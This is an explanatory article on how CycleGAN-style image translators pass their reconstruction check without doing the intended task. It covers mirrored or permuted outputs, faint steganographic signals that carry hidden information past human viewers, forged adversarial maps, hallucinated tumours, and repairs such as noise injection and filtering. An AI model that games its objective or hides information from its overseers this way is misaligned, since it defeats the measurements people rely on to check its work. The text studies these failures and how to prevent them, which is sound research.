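# How models trained to make their outputs reconstructable satisfy the check without doing the intended task

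## What a reconstruction check measures and what it leaves open

A reconstruction check is a way of training a neural network when nobody can supply the right answers. One network turns an input into a different form, such as a picture in another style or a written description. A second network tries to reconstruct the input from that output, and training adjusts both networks until the reconstruction closely matches the original. Human translators use the same method when they translate a French translation back into English and compare it with the original English text.

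Suppose a designer wants a network that takes an aerial photograph of a neighbourhood and draws its street map. The intended property is what she wants of the output, which here means that roads on the map run where they run in the photograph and parks appear as parks. To measure this directly, she needs a correct map for every photograph, or people to inspect every result. Without either, she can still measure how well a second network rebuilds the photograph from the map. That measurement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the intended property.

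An accurate map helps the second network reconstruct the photograph because its roads are in the right places. But a street map doesn't record the colour of a roof, so even a good one can fail to yield the photograph. The second network can also reconstruct the photograph exactly from a bad map if the map's errors are systematic enough to undo.

The generator is the network whose output people judge (here, the one that draws the map), and the reconstructor is the network that rebuilds the input from that output.

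### How training on a round trip works

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, engineers define a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly and small when it does well. They run the network on a batch of examples, calculate how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shift every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. They repeat this many thousands of times. If two settings of the parameters give the same loss, the loss provides no basis for selecting the one the designer intended. Which one training reaches then depends on something else, such as the layout of the network or its random starting point.

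The simplest reconstruction check is the autoencoder, which joins two networks end to end. An encoder turns the input into a shorter list of numbers, the code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from it. The reconstruction loss measures the difference between the original input and the rebuilt one. An autoencoder needs no labels because each input serves as its own answer. The code can be a string of meaningless numbers as long as the decoder can use it.

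*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of image. The paper notes that this amounts to training two autoencoders together, each of which must use an image of the other kind as its intermediate code. When CycleGAN turns photographs into maps and back, the map is the code. The designer therefore cares what the code looks like, but the reconstruction loss still depends only on how closely the final photograph matches the original.

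CycleGAN can learn to translate photographs into maps from a set of each, with no record of which photograph belongs with which map. This is useful because earlier image translation models needed matched pairs, which are expensive to collect and for some tasks can't exist. Zhu and colleagues point out, for example, that nobody can define the correct zebra for a given horse.

Part of the training signal comes from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated maps from real ones. The generator's loss falls when the discriminator classifies a generated map as real, which pushes the generator towards realistic output. A second discriminator does the same for photographs. Neither compares an output with its input, so a flawless map of the wrong neighbourhood can get the best possible score. Zhu and colleagues recognised this problem. They wrote that infinitely many translators would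 produce the right overall mix of maps, and that training on the discriminators alone often collapsed into producing the same output for every input.

The cycle-consistency loss was their remedy. Write F for the network that turns photographs into maps and G for the one that turns maps into photographs. (These letters follow Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*; Zhu and colleagues use them the other way round.) For photographs x and maps y, the loss is

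E‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + E‖F(G(y)) − y‖

In the first term, F(x) is the map that F generates from the photograph x, and G(F(x)) is the photograph that G reconstructs from that map. Subtracting x gives the error at each pixel. The double bars combine those errors into a single number (CycleGAN uses their absolute values), and E takes the average over all photographs. The second term measures the same kind of error for a real map, which G turns into a photograph and F turns back into a map. F is therefore the generator in the first term and the reconstructor in the second, and G the reverse. The full objective adds the losses from the two discriminators to the cycle-consistency loss, which Zhu and colleagues multiplied by ten.

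Combining the cycle-consistency loss with the discriminators works better than using either alone, at least on a task where Zhu and colleagues could check the answers. They trained CycleGAN to turn photographs of streets into label maps, which mark every pixel as road, building, tree and so on, and they kept the true label maps for scoring. The combination got 58% of pixels right, and the cycle-consistency loss alone got 10%. The discriminators alone got 53%, but that overstates how well they worked, because that version produced the same label map for every photograph. A comparable system that learned from matched pairs got 85%. Zhu and colleagues suspected that no unpaired method could close some gaps of this kind. For example, CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for tree and building.

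### The right score with the wrong map

A network can label trees as buildings and still reconstruct well, because its partner can learn to swap them back. Maps can be wrong in a similar way. If F and G work perfectly, and each map is then flipped left to right after F produces it and flipped back before it reaches G, every photograph still returns exactly as before and the cycle-consistency loss stays at zero. The discriminator can't detect the flip either, provided that mirror-image street layouts are as common as the originals. Yet almost every photograph now gets a wrong map, with left turns where the right turns should be.

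The general version of this is the re-encoding argument. Let T be any invertible shuffle of the maps that preserves their distribution. In other words, T sends each map to some map, one to one, and the collection as a whole keeps the same mix. Replace F with "F, then T", and replace G with "T undone, then G". The round trip from a photograph becomes

G(T⁻¹(T(F(x)))) = G(F(x)) = x

and the round trip from a map becomes

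T(F(G(T⁻¹(y)))) = T(T⁻¹(y)) = y

Both terms of the loss are still zero, and the outputs are as realistic as before. The maps F(x) already had the right distribution, and T preserves it. T⁻¹(y) is as typical a map as y, so G turns it into an equally typical photograph. If T sends every map to a different one, every photograph gets the wrong map, but the objective does not change.

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) proved this formally in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, with the shuffle on the input side. Their theorem guarantees that the altered translator differs from the original on a nonzero share of inputs, though not necessarily on every photograph, and the size of that share depends on the shuffle. They also proved the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one shuffle, so there are as many perfect solutions as shuffles. Many shuffles exist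 wherever the data vary continuously, as images do with lighting or the size of objects. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*. Replacing each value x in a bell curve with mean μ by 2μ − x swaps it with an equally common value on the other side of the mean, so the curve keeps its shape.

Many such shuffles are too irregular for a network to learn. Moriakov and colleagues tested whether a network would learn one by training CycleGAN to translate MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into MNIST. Both sets of images came from the same collection, so the natural solution was to leave each digit unchanged. CycleGAN instead tended to permute the digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. Their generator had no skip connections (shortcuts that carry an image's detail past the middle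 layers), which probably made copying harder than it would be in many image translators, but the loss did nothing to prevent the permutation.

They also measured how much the loss penalizes a wrong answer, using translations between two types of brain scan. They took a network that had not learned any shuffle, flipped its finished outputs left to right, and recalculated the loss. It rose by about a fifth, from 0.83 to 1.01. The flip made the translations much worse, and in one direction their signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of closeness to the true scan, fell from 23.8 to 15.4.

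An extra term, the identity loss, can discourage such a flip by penalising a translator for altering an image that is already of the target kind. Zhu and colleagues added it for certain tasks because CycleGAN often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets, which satisfied the discriminators and the cycle-consistency loss just as well. In the brain-scan test, an identity loss with a weight of 10 gave a loss of 0.46 for the normal outputs and 2.31 for the flipped ones. The accuracy of the normal outputs hardly changed, going from 23.8 to 24.6. The term is hard to apply where it matters most, when the two kinds of image differ a lot. The right translation then has to change the input heavily, so the designer must lower the weight of the identity loss to get reasonable results.

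In practice CycleGAN produces fewer shuffles than the theory allows. Moriakov and colleagues conclude that the loss doesn't prevent them, and guess that the network architecture has a major influence. This fits with what Zhu and colleagues observed. Their generators changed colours and textures readily but had little success with shapes, and made only minimal changes when trained to turn dogs into cats. A network that tends to leave shapes where they are won't easily learn to mirror a map. This tendency is somewhat reassuring for maps, but less so for tasks where the correct translation moves things around.

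The problem is not limited to CycleGAN. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) covers methods that combine realistic output with invertibility, and finds that neither constraint guarantees that a translation conserves the meaning of a particular input. Shrestha and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in newer methods that match distributions, where a handwritten 2 can come out as a printed 9. They also prove that a single correct input-output pair, which a reconstruction check doesn't use, can remove the ambiguity under certain conditions. The main one is that, for each input feature, there is some group of output features for which it is the only shared influence. Training must also prefer translators in which input features have as few influences on output features as possible. Those requirements cut the possible shuffles down to a limited set, and each remaining shuffle gets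 almost every input wrong. Mirroring a bell curve, for example, leaves only the mean in place. One randomly chosen pair therefore rules out all of them with probability one. For real images of 128 by 128 pixels, they report that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results.

### The right map with something extra in it

A generator can also pass the check with a map that looks correct. Chu and colleagues observe that a single street map fits a vast number of photographs, which differ in the colour of the rooftops or the position of the trees. An ordinary map doesn't record these differences, so the reconstruction loss can't reach zero. The generator can lower the loss by adding detail too faint for a person to see.

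An image has plenty of room for that detail. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 brightness values, each usually on a scale of 256 steps. Moving a value by one step, or leaving it alone, stores one bit, so the whole image can hold about 24 kilobytes. That is enough for a compressed copy of a photograph of the same size, and the eye wouldn't notice the changes. Chu and colleagues found a nearly imperceptible signal of this sort in CycleGAN's maps.

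Information that the reconstructor can read and a person cannot forms a hidden channel. Researchers call this result steganography, the older word for hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking image or text, but they don't imply that the network intends anything. The visible map may well be accurate, but a low reconstruction loss is no longer evidence that it is, because the reconstructor may be relying on the faint signal and hardly at all on the roads. According to Chu and colleagues, the designers hoped the generator would encode the photograph "semantically", in the things the map depicts, but the loss has no term for where the information is stored.

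### Goodhart's law and the names for gaming a target

Economists met a similar problem in the 1970s, when central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account on a central-banking blog that reads as Goodhart's own, reports that each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily, and that by 1975 this relationship seemed to have broken down most for the chosen measures. The British economist Charles Goodhart drew a general lesson that year in a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, which he later reprinted as a chapter, *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Takeda and Ueda quote him as writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The blog account describes this as a throwaway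 line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Goodhart's law is best known in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern, drawing on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, wrote this in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Later writers have split the law into four variants, according to how the measure diverges from the goal.

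The law applies well to reconstruction checks. Among maps that people have drawn, how well someone could rebuild the landscape from a map is probably a good proxy for its accuracy and detail. But training searches among all the maps a network can produce, including mirrored ones and ones that hide a photograph in their lowest bits.

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving what the designer wanted. The mirrored map is an example because it satisfies every term of CycleGAN's objective but would send a driver the wrong way.

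Reward hacking is specification gaming in a system trained or selected for a high score, called the reward. The term is used most often in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

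## CycleGAN hides aerial photographs inside maps

Zhu and colleagues noted in the original CycleGAN paper that reconstructed images were often close to the originals, even when one kind of image holds much more varied information than the other, as with aerial photographs and maps. A street map alone shouldn't allow such a close reconstruction of an aerial photograph, but they didn't comment further.

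Chu and colleagues investigated this later in 2017. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and about 1,000 maps for 500 epochs (passes through the whole collection), compared with 200 in the original experiments. As before, F draws the maps and G rebuilds the photographs from them.

### The dots on the roof

One test photograph, which was not in the training set, shows a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof is solid grey in the map that F generated from it, but the dots reappear in the same pattern in the photograph that G reconstructed from that map. Chu and colleagues saw similar results with nearly every photograph they tried, and also when they trained CycleGAN on other collections of images.

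G's only input is the map. If roofs in the training photographs often had dots, G might have added some by default, but they wouldn't have matched the exact pattern. The information had to be somewhere in the map's grey area.

To look for the hidden signal, the researchers used adaptive histogram equalisation, which exaggerates contrast around each pixel. If the brightness values in a patch differ by only two or three steps, the technique spreads them out until the eye can tell them apart. It revealed a fine texture in regions of the generated map that had looked empty. A real map given the same treatment lacked this extra signal.

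An imperfect generator could leave texture like this by accident, however, and the pictures don't show that G makes any use of it.

### Spoiling the map with noise

If G does use the texture, then damaging the texture should damage the photograph. Chu and colleagues added random noise z to the generated map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

V = E‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖

G(F(x)) is the usual reconstruction, and G(F(x) + z) is the reconstruction from the noisy map. V is the average difference between the two, estimated from 50 photographs.

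They varied the noise's amplitude, ε, and its spatial correlation, σ. The amplitude is the typical size of the change to a pixel's value, and the spatial correlation sets the distance over which neighbouring pixels change together. When σ is low, every pixel changes independently and the noise looks like grain, while a higher σ makes it look like soft blotches.

V came close to its maximum as soon as ε reached 3/256, or three steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. A person wouldn't notice noise that faint on a map. Stronger noise did little more damage, which suggests that the faint noise had already destroyed most of what G relied on. Smooth noise did little, and V fell quickly to its minimum once σ reached 2. The signal therefore seems to lie in small differences between neighbouring pixels, which grainy noise destroys and smooth noise leaves mostly intact.

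Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. JPEG compression discards fine detail that the eye barely registers, and the hidden signal is that kind of detail.

Chu and colleagues concluded that most of the information about the photograph is in the faint, fine-grained signal, and that G is fairly robust to changes in what people perceive as the map. The noise test supports the first claim better than the second. Smooth noise adds faint blotches but doesn't move any roads, so a low V under smooth noise can't show that the roads don't matter to the reconstruction. Showing that would require a test in which the visible map and the hidden signal conflict, and another of their experiments does roughly this.

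### Adding a tree, and forging a map

First, though, they tested whether the signal behaves like a code. Chu and colleagues took a photograph x with a grass field in it and edited in a tree, at one spot to make x′ and at another to make x″. They then calculated how each tree altered the map:

Δ′ = F(x′) − F(x)

Δ″ = F(x″) − F(x)

When they added both differences to the original map and gave the result to G, the reconstruction contained both trees and no unexpected artefacts. Their explanation is that the differences are small enough for G to respond to them in a nearly straight line:

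G(F(x) + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ G(F(x)) + dG·Δ′ + dG·Δ″

Here dG is the rate at which the reconstruction changes as the map changes. Each faint pattern adds its own tree without disturbing the other. Scaling each pattern up or down changed the reconstruction roughly in proportion.

Random changes to G's input ruin its output, but the faint changes that F makes add one tree each and leave the rest of the picture intact. The test therefore rules out a simpler explanation of the noise results, that any small change to G's input ruins its output.

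The pattern that encodes a tree depends on the map around it, though. Adding Δ′ to the map of a different photograph didn't reliably produce a tree and sometimes produced artefacts. The change also spread far beyond the place where the tree stood. The tree still appeared when Chu and colleagues masked out the distant pixels, so it isn't clear what the distant changes are for.

In the forging experiment they set F aside. They chose a target photograph x\* and an unrelated map y₀, and searched for a map that G would turn into the target:

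y\* = arg min ‖G(y) − x\*‖, taken over all maps y

They searched by using gradient descent, the method that trains the networks, to adjust the map's pixels while keeping the networks fixed. Adding a faint signal to y₀ was enough to produce the chosen photograph, and this worked from virtually any starting map. The forged map y\* looked the same as y₀ to a person.

G can therefore turn a map of one neighbourhood into a photograph of another. When the visible streets and the faint signal conflict, the reconstruction matches the signal. In an ordinary map from F the two are consistent, so G may well use both, but a good reconstruction no longer requires the streets to be correct.

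An input of this kind is called an adversarial example. It contains a change too small for a person to notice that makes a network produce the output an attacker wants. Adversarial examples are best known from image classifiers, where faint changes can turn a correct label into a wrong one. With CycleGAN, anyone who can tamper slightly with the input can decide what the translated image will show. Chu and colleagues recommended modifying the cycle-consistency loss before anyone used it in serious applications.

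### Why the reconstructor cooperates

The forging experiment also helps explain how ordinary training produces a hidden signal. A pure map leaves out much of what a photograph shows, so as long as F draws pure maps, G can't reconstruct details such as the roofs without some error. If F's maps happen to be very slightly lighter wherever a roof was dark, G's reconstruction improves when it responds to this trace, so training strengthens the response. To adjust F, training calculates how each pixel of the map would have to change to bring G's output closer to the photograph. The forging experiment uses the same calculation but changes the pixels directly, while training changes F's parameters so that F produces the changed pixels. Chu and colleagues therefore describe CycleGAN's training as a continual adversarial attack on G, and consider it nearly certain that F learns to make adversarial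 maps.

In the usual kind of attack, the target network stays fixed or its owners train it to resist, but here training makes G easier to attack. A more sensitive G can work from a fainter signal, and the discriminator is less likely to reject a map that carries a fainter signal. G and the network that produces the map can therefore satisfy the whole objective more easily. Chu and colleagues call this cooperation. Their evidence is that the change needed to forge a convincing map got smaller as training went on.

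The explanation predicts this, but they give no figures for it. They also didn't run the same test on a G trained without the cycle-consistency loss, so part of the decline could come from G getting better at producing detailed photographs. They cite earlier studies of variational autoencoders, which are autoencoders trained with random noise in their codes, where attackers had to make noticeable changes to the input. The comparison is suggestive, but those networks differ from CycleGAN in more than their loss.

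It is less obvious why the discriminator fails to detect the signal. Real maps don't contain it, and the discriminator that Zhu and colleagues designed examines overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels, so it should be able to detect fine texture. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, suggest that the task may be too hard because the discriminator never compares a real map with a generated map of the same place. It has to learn what maps look like in general, and a difference of a few brightness levels may be too small to detect.

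### How much a faint signal can carry

The earlier estimate of 24 kilobytes allowed only two options for each of the 196,608 brightness values in a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. A rough calculation, which doesn't come from any of these papers, gives a higher limit. Suppose that the generator may lower each value by one step, leave it alone or raise it by one step. Three equally available options carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, so the whole image can carry at most

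196,608 × 1.585 ≈ 311,600 bits

or about 39 kilobytes. If the changes may run from three steps down to three steps up, about the size of the noise that spoiled the reconstructions, there are seven options and the limit rises to about 69 kilobytes.

An uncompressed photograph of the same size takes up 197 kilobytes, five times the 39-kilobyte limit, so the signal can't hold an arbitrary photograph value for value, only a compressed one. The real capacity is lower than the limit. White roads can't get any lighter, and G would have to read every step without error to reach it.

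*Style as Cover* (2026) recounts that Baluja built a system that embeds a full-colour secret image in a cover image of the same resolution. He trained its networks explicitly to hide images, which is not part of CycleGAN's objective.

### A short paper and a later check

Chu and colleagues presented the paper at a workshop of the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. It is short, and several of its results rest on very few examples. The tree test uses edits to one photograph, and the forging experiment shows one target photograph made from two different maps. They give no success rate for "virtually any" starting map and no numbers for the JPEG result. They don't report whether a second training run would behave the same way, and they didn't measure the maps' accuracy. The abstract on Google's research site is more cautious than the paper. In it, they claim only that CycleGAN tends to hide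 "at least some information" about its input.

Bashkirova and colleagues have since independently confirmed the main finding. They trained CycleGAN for 200 epochs, so the hidden signal doesn't depend on the unusually long training run. They used aerial photographs paired with maps, and video game frames paired with label maps. In one game frame, CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, but still reconstructed the car perfectly.

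They also added a comparison missing from the first noise test. In the round trip from frame to label map and back, the error rose rapidly with a little noise on the label map, then levelled off at an amplitude of about ten brightness steps. In the opposite round trip, from label map to frame and back, the error grew in proportion to the noise. A frame has room for everything in a label map, so F and G don't need to hide information in that direction. The contrast supports the view that they hide information when the intermediate image has too little room for it.

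Another of their experiments complicates that view. They trained CycleGAN to translate between images of two computer-generated people performing the same actions, with the same background, lighting and viewpoint. Each image of one person has exactly one counterpart showing the other, and neither contains much that the other lacks. To their surprise, the hidden signal still appeared. A shortage of room is therefore enough to produce hiding but isn't necessary for it. This is plausibly because translations are never perfect, and a faint signal lets G correct F's small errors. The reconstruction loss falls by the same amount whether F improves the picture or adds a hidden correction.

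### Whether the network cheated

The first reports of the finding were calm. Clark (2017) called it "accidental steganography" in *Generative steganography, automated data fuzzing with imgaug*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. A year later, the general press covered it as a story about cheating. According to UnHerd (2019), TechCrunch ran a headline about a clever AI that had hidden data from its creator to cheat at its task, and the Daily Mail ran a similar one with "CHEAT" in capitals. Hackaday's *Cheating AI Caught Hiding Data Using Steganography* (2019) described a "cheat-sheet" and a Google experiment that had gone wrong.

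Chu and colleagues themselves wrote that the model learns to "cheat", in quotation marks, and they presented the paper at a workshop called "Machine Deception". But some press accounts added a story that isn't in the paper. TechCrunch wrote that the team had been trying to speed up the production of Google's maps when the network performed suspiciously well. The paper studies CycleGAN's behaviour, and the maps are a standard set of about a thousand images.

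The hidden signal can arise in training without the network planning it or trying to conceal it from people, though the headlines imply both. F and G develop the signal through many small adjustments, each of which lowers the loss a little. The signal is faint because the discriminator penalises maps that look wrong, and no term in the objective refers to a human observer. People can't see the signal because the eye doesn't pick up a difference of three brightness steps.

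TechCrunch's article was more careful than its headline, and explained that the machine had found a way round a task it couldn't do properly. UnHerd went further and argued that there was no cunning at all, only mindless trial and error, in which the system generated a vast number of candidate solutions and discarded the ones that failed. UnHerd was right that there was no cunning but wrong about the method. Gradient descent doesn't try out complete solutions at random. As soon as G could make any use of the hidden signal, gradient descent pushed both F and G towards using it. Chance played a smaller part than the article suggests, so other networks trained in this way are likely to learn the same solution.

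"Cheating" is a fair word for the result in the sense that the model passed a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. But the model didn't break a rule, because the loss did not specify where in the map the information should go.

### Whether the generator learned to draw maps

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, makes a stronger technical claim. According to the collection, the generator hides a "full-resolution blueprint" of the photograph in the map instead of learning the intended translation, in which a given cluster of pixels stands for a building.

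The maps look convincing. Zhu and colleagues showed people pairs of one real and one generated map and asked them to pick the real one. They picked CycleGAN's map in 23% of trials, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. None of the comparable methods that learned without matched pairs got above 3%. But this test measures only realism, so it doesn't show whether each map fits its photograph.

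Later studies compared CycleGAN's maps with the correct ones. *Geometry-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks for One-Sided Unsupervised Domain Mapping* (2018) counts a pixel as right if each of its three colour values is within five steps of the true map's. CycleGAN got 42% of pixels right, compared with 19% for a version trained without the cycle-consistency loss. Bashkirova and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each category of map feature and averaged the results. CycleGAN scored 0.233, more than three quarters of the 0.301 scored by a network trained on matched pairs.

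Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Map Generation from Large Scale Incomplete and Inaccurate Data Labels*, counted individual houses in Austin, Texas. They counted a house as found if the drawn shape and the one on the reference map overlapped by at least 30% of their combined area. CycleGAN found 46% of the houses on the reference map, and 55% of the houses it drew matched one there. For a network trained on matched pairs, the figures were 73% and 82%. The reference map was missing many real houses, so some of the houses CycleGAN drew without a match were probably correct.

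CycleGAN learned a mediocre version of the intended translation and hid further information in the maps. It found nearly half of the houses, which a generator that had learned nothing about what the photographs depict could not have done. Chu and colleagues claimed no more than this. They suggested that a network unable to hide information might learn "more semantically meaningful" correspondences, which implies that the existing ones already had some meaning. Calling the hidden signal a "full-resolution blueprint" is also too strong, since they described the reconstructions as nearly identical to the originals and didn't measure how much information the signal carried.

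Dharna and colleagues are right on the narrower point that the network can reconstruct a photograph without having translated it correctly, as the car labelled as a building and a tree shows. The cycle-consistency loss still seems to have improved the maps, since accuracy more than doubled with it. It probably did so by forcing different photographs to produce different maps, which the discriminators alone don't do.

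If so, another way of tying each map to its photograph should work about as well, even if it doesn't require reconstructing the roofs in the photograph. *Geometry-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks for One-Sided Unsupervised Domain Mapping* describes a method that drops the reconstructor and requires only that a photograph rotated by 90 degrees produce the same map, also rotated by 90 degrees. The resulting maps got 41% of pixels right, almost exactly as many as CycleGAN's.

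## Attempts to stop image translators from hiding information

A faint signal hidden in translated images is harmful when the images are used as data for something else, as in microscopy, though it does no harm to someone who only reads a street map.

### Training images with missing nuclei

Biologists use segmentation networks to outline every cell nucleus in a fluorescence microscope image. These networks are normally trained on images in which experts have outlined the nuclei by hand. That work is slow, and experts don't always agree. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) started with the outlines instead. They placed random ellipses on a blank image to make a mask, which marks where each nucleus should be, and trained CycleGAN to turn masks into realistic microscope images. Each mask would then provide the outlines for its image.

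CycleGAN often left nuclei out of the images it generated. In one severe case the image showed a single nucleus, yet the reconstructor recovered the whole mask almost perfectly because the generator had hidden a compressed copy of the mask in the image. The discriminator had little basis for penalizing the omissions, since a microscope image with a few nuclei missing looks as real as a complete one.

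A segmentation network trained on such pairs is given outlines where the image is empty. Utz and colleagues trained StarDist, a popular segmentation network for nuclei, on 1,500 synthetic images and tested it on real ones from a public collection with many kinds of cell. They counted a nucleus as found if StarDist's outline and the correct one overlapped by at least half of their combined area. Of the nuclei StarDist marked, 74% matched a real one. When the researchers suppressed the hidden signal with a filter, this rose to 94%, while the share of real nuclei that StarDist found hardly changed (64% before and 61% after). These results are what one would expect if the bad pairs had trained StarDist to mark nuclei in empty places.

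A microscope image can hold all the information in a mask, so a lack of capacity can't explain the hiding here. Bashkirova and colleagues saw no such hiding when CycleGAN turned label maps into video game frames and back, where the intermediate image also has capacity to spare. The discriminator may explain the difference. If it accepts images with missing nuclei, the generator can omit them from the visible image and encode them in the faint signal instead.

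### Invented tumours and place names

Image translators can also add visible details that have no basis in the source image, which is a separate fault from hiding real information about the source.

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained CycleGAN to translate Flair brain scans into T1 scans, two types of MRI image that show the same brain with different contrast. Half of the Flair training scans showed tumours. The researchers varied the share of T1 training scans with tumours from 0% to 100% and trained new models at each of eleven settings. A classifier with 80% accuracy, used in place of a doctor, then judged the translations of 300 scans that the models had not trained on.

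The classifier found more tumours in the translations when the T1 training scans contained more of them. CycleGAN removed tumours when all the T1 training scans were healthy, and added them to healthy brains when all the T1 training scans had tumours. Cohen and colleagues called this a "caricature example", and the scans were synthetic, but hospitals collect images in ways that give one set more sick patients than another.

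The discriminator's task causes this, because its training set defines what T1 scans look like as a collection, including how many have tumours. If every real T1 scan has a tumour, a translation without one looks fake, so a generator that matched the collection perfectly would have to add a tumour to every healthy brain. The cycle-consistency loss doesn't prevent this, because the reconstructor can learn to remove the tumour and use a hidden signal to restore the tissue that belongs there.

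For comparison, Cohen and colleagues trained two other kinds of model on matched pairs of scans. One had a discriminator that received each translation together with its source. The classifier's results for this model varied less, but the model's pixel errors still changed with the share of tumour scans in the training set. The other had no discriminator and learned only from the difference between each pixel and the correct one. It showed the least bias and made large errors only on scans with tumours when its training set had contained none.

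Cohen and colleagues advised against using translated scans for diagnosis, but had no objection to using them as extra training data for other networks. The nuclei study shows that using them for training has its own risk. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a later review of cancer imaging, repeats the warning about diagnosing patients and suggests an additional reconstruction loss for regions where annotations mark a feature such as a tumour. This could help with annotated data, but unpaired translation is most attractive when annotations are missing.

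Printed maps show town names and aerial photographs don't, so a network that learns from printed maps to turn photographs into maps invents place names. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how translation in the opposite direction hides real names. A network that turns a map into an aerial photograph can't visibly include the town's name, so it hides the name in a normal-looking photograph, and a second network then prints the correct name on the reconstructed map. The reconstruction loss causes the hiding and the discriminator causes the invention, so fixing one problem may not fix the other.

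### Adding noise during training

Most of the early repairs target the hidden signal. In 2017 Chu and colleagues had spoiled CycleGAN's reconstructions by adding faint noise to finished maps. Bashkirova and colleagues added the noise during training instead, so that the reconstruction loss for photographs became

E‖G(F(x) + z) − x‖

F draws the map from the photograph x, and G reconstructs the photograph from the map. Each time, training adds new noise z to the map before G receives it, with a typical size of about eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale. If the noise overwrites a faint pattern in the map, G can't learn to use the pattern, so drawing it doesn't improve the reconstruction.

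They also tried a second kind of discriminator, the guess discriminator, which receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and has to pick out the fake. Unlike an ordinary discriminator, it can compare two maps of the same place, because the reconstructed map F(G(y)) should show the same streets as the real map y. F also generates the reconstructed map, so any trace that F tends to leave in its maps should be easier to detect by comparison.

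To measure how much G relied on hidden signals, they replaced each colour in a generated map with the nearest colour that real maps use. This erases faint variations but leaves the visible map almost unchanged. They then measured how much the reconstruction error grew. The table shows this increase and the maps' average accuracy across categories, for video game frames with label maps and aerial photographs with street maps.

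| Training method | Increase in error, frames | Accuracy, frames | Increase in error, aerial photographs | Accuracy, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 0.226 | 21.8 | 0.233 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 9.2 | 0.240 | 12.3 | 0.242 |
| CycleGAN with guess discriminator | 11.4 | 0.237 | 7.5 | 0.241 |
| Network trained on matched pairs | – | 0.404 | – | 0.301 |

Both repairs sharply reduced G's reliance on hidden signals without making the maps less accurate, but the gain in accuracy was small. On street maps, noise closed about an eighth of the gap between CycleGAN and the network that learned from matched pairs, and on video game frames it closed about a twelfth. Hiding therefore seems to have been a minor reason for CycleGAN's inaccuracy, at least on these two tasks. The repairs helped more in translating between two computer-generated actors, where noise cut the average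 squared error by about a third.

Some of the improvement on video game frames may come from a lower weight on the cycle-consistency loss. In those runs, Bashkirova and colleagues reduced it from 10 to between 3 and 5 with noise, and to 1.5 or less with the guess discriminator. But they also tried lower weights without either repair, and report that the translations became unreliable. The street map run with noise kept the original weight.

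Noise limits how much a faint signal can carry, but some capacity remains. According to Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a signal of typical size s under random noise of typical size n can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + s²/n²)

bits per value. For a signal of three steps under noise of eight steps, that comes to about 0.095 bits. Over a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, it adds up to roughly 2.3 kilobytes, compared with about 69 kilobytes without noise. A trained network probably won't get close to the theoretical limit, but 2.3 kilobytes would be enough for the colours of several hundred roofs. The reconstruction loss still falls whenever G receives such information, so the incentive to hide it remains.

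The guess discriminator has a similar weakness. It penalises only the traces it detects, and undetected traces still lower the reconstruction loss. CycleGAN trained with this discriminator still hid the road markings in the video game frames.

Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, applied noise to a system that learns to label driving scenes. They describe the hidden signals as watermarks in the label maps and report that these largely prevented the system from learning. They tried both ordinary random noise and the kind that rounding introduces.

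### Removing the fine detail

Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, put a denoiser, a network that cleans up grainy photographs, between the two networks. The hidden signal looks much like grain. They wanted to turn daytime driving images into night-time ones for use as training data. Segmentation networks trained on the results did better than those trained on images from ordinary CycleGAN or from two other translators.

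Utz and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a simple calculation, the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. For an image of N by M pixels with brightness I(x, y), the strength of each pattern is

C(i, j) = α(i) α(j) Σₓ Σᵧ I(x, y) cos(π(2x + 1)i / 2N) cos(π(2y + 1)j / 2M)

Here i and j set how rapidly the pattern alternates between light and dark across and down the image, and α is a scaling factor. Small values of i and j give a broad gradient, and large values give a pattern that changes from one pixel to the next. The filter sets the strengths for the highest 50% of frequencies to zero and converts the rest back into an image. JPEG compression, which also destroyed the hidden signal, uses the same transform. Only the reconstructor receives the filtered image. The discriminator still evaluates the unfiltered version, so the generator has to keep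 producing realistic fine detail.

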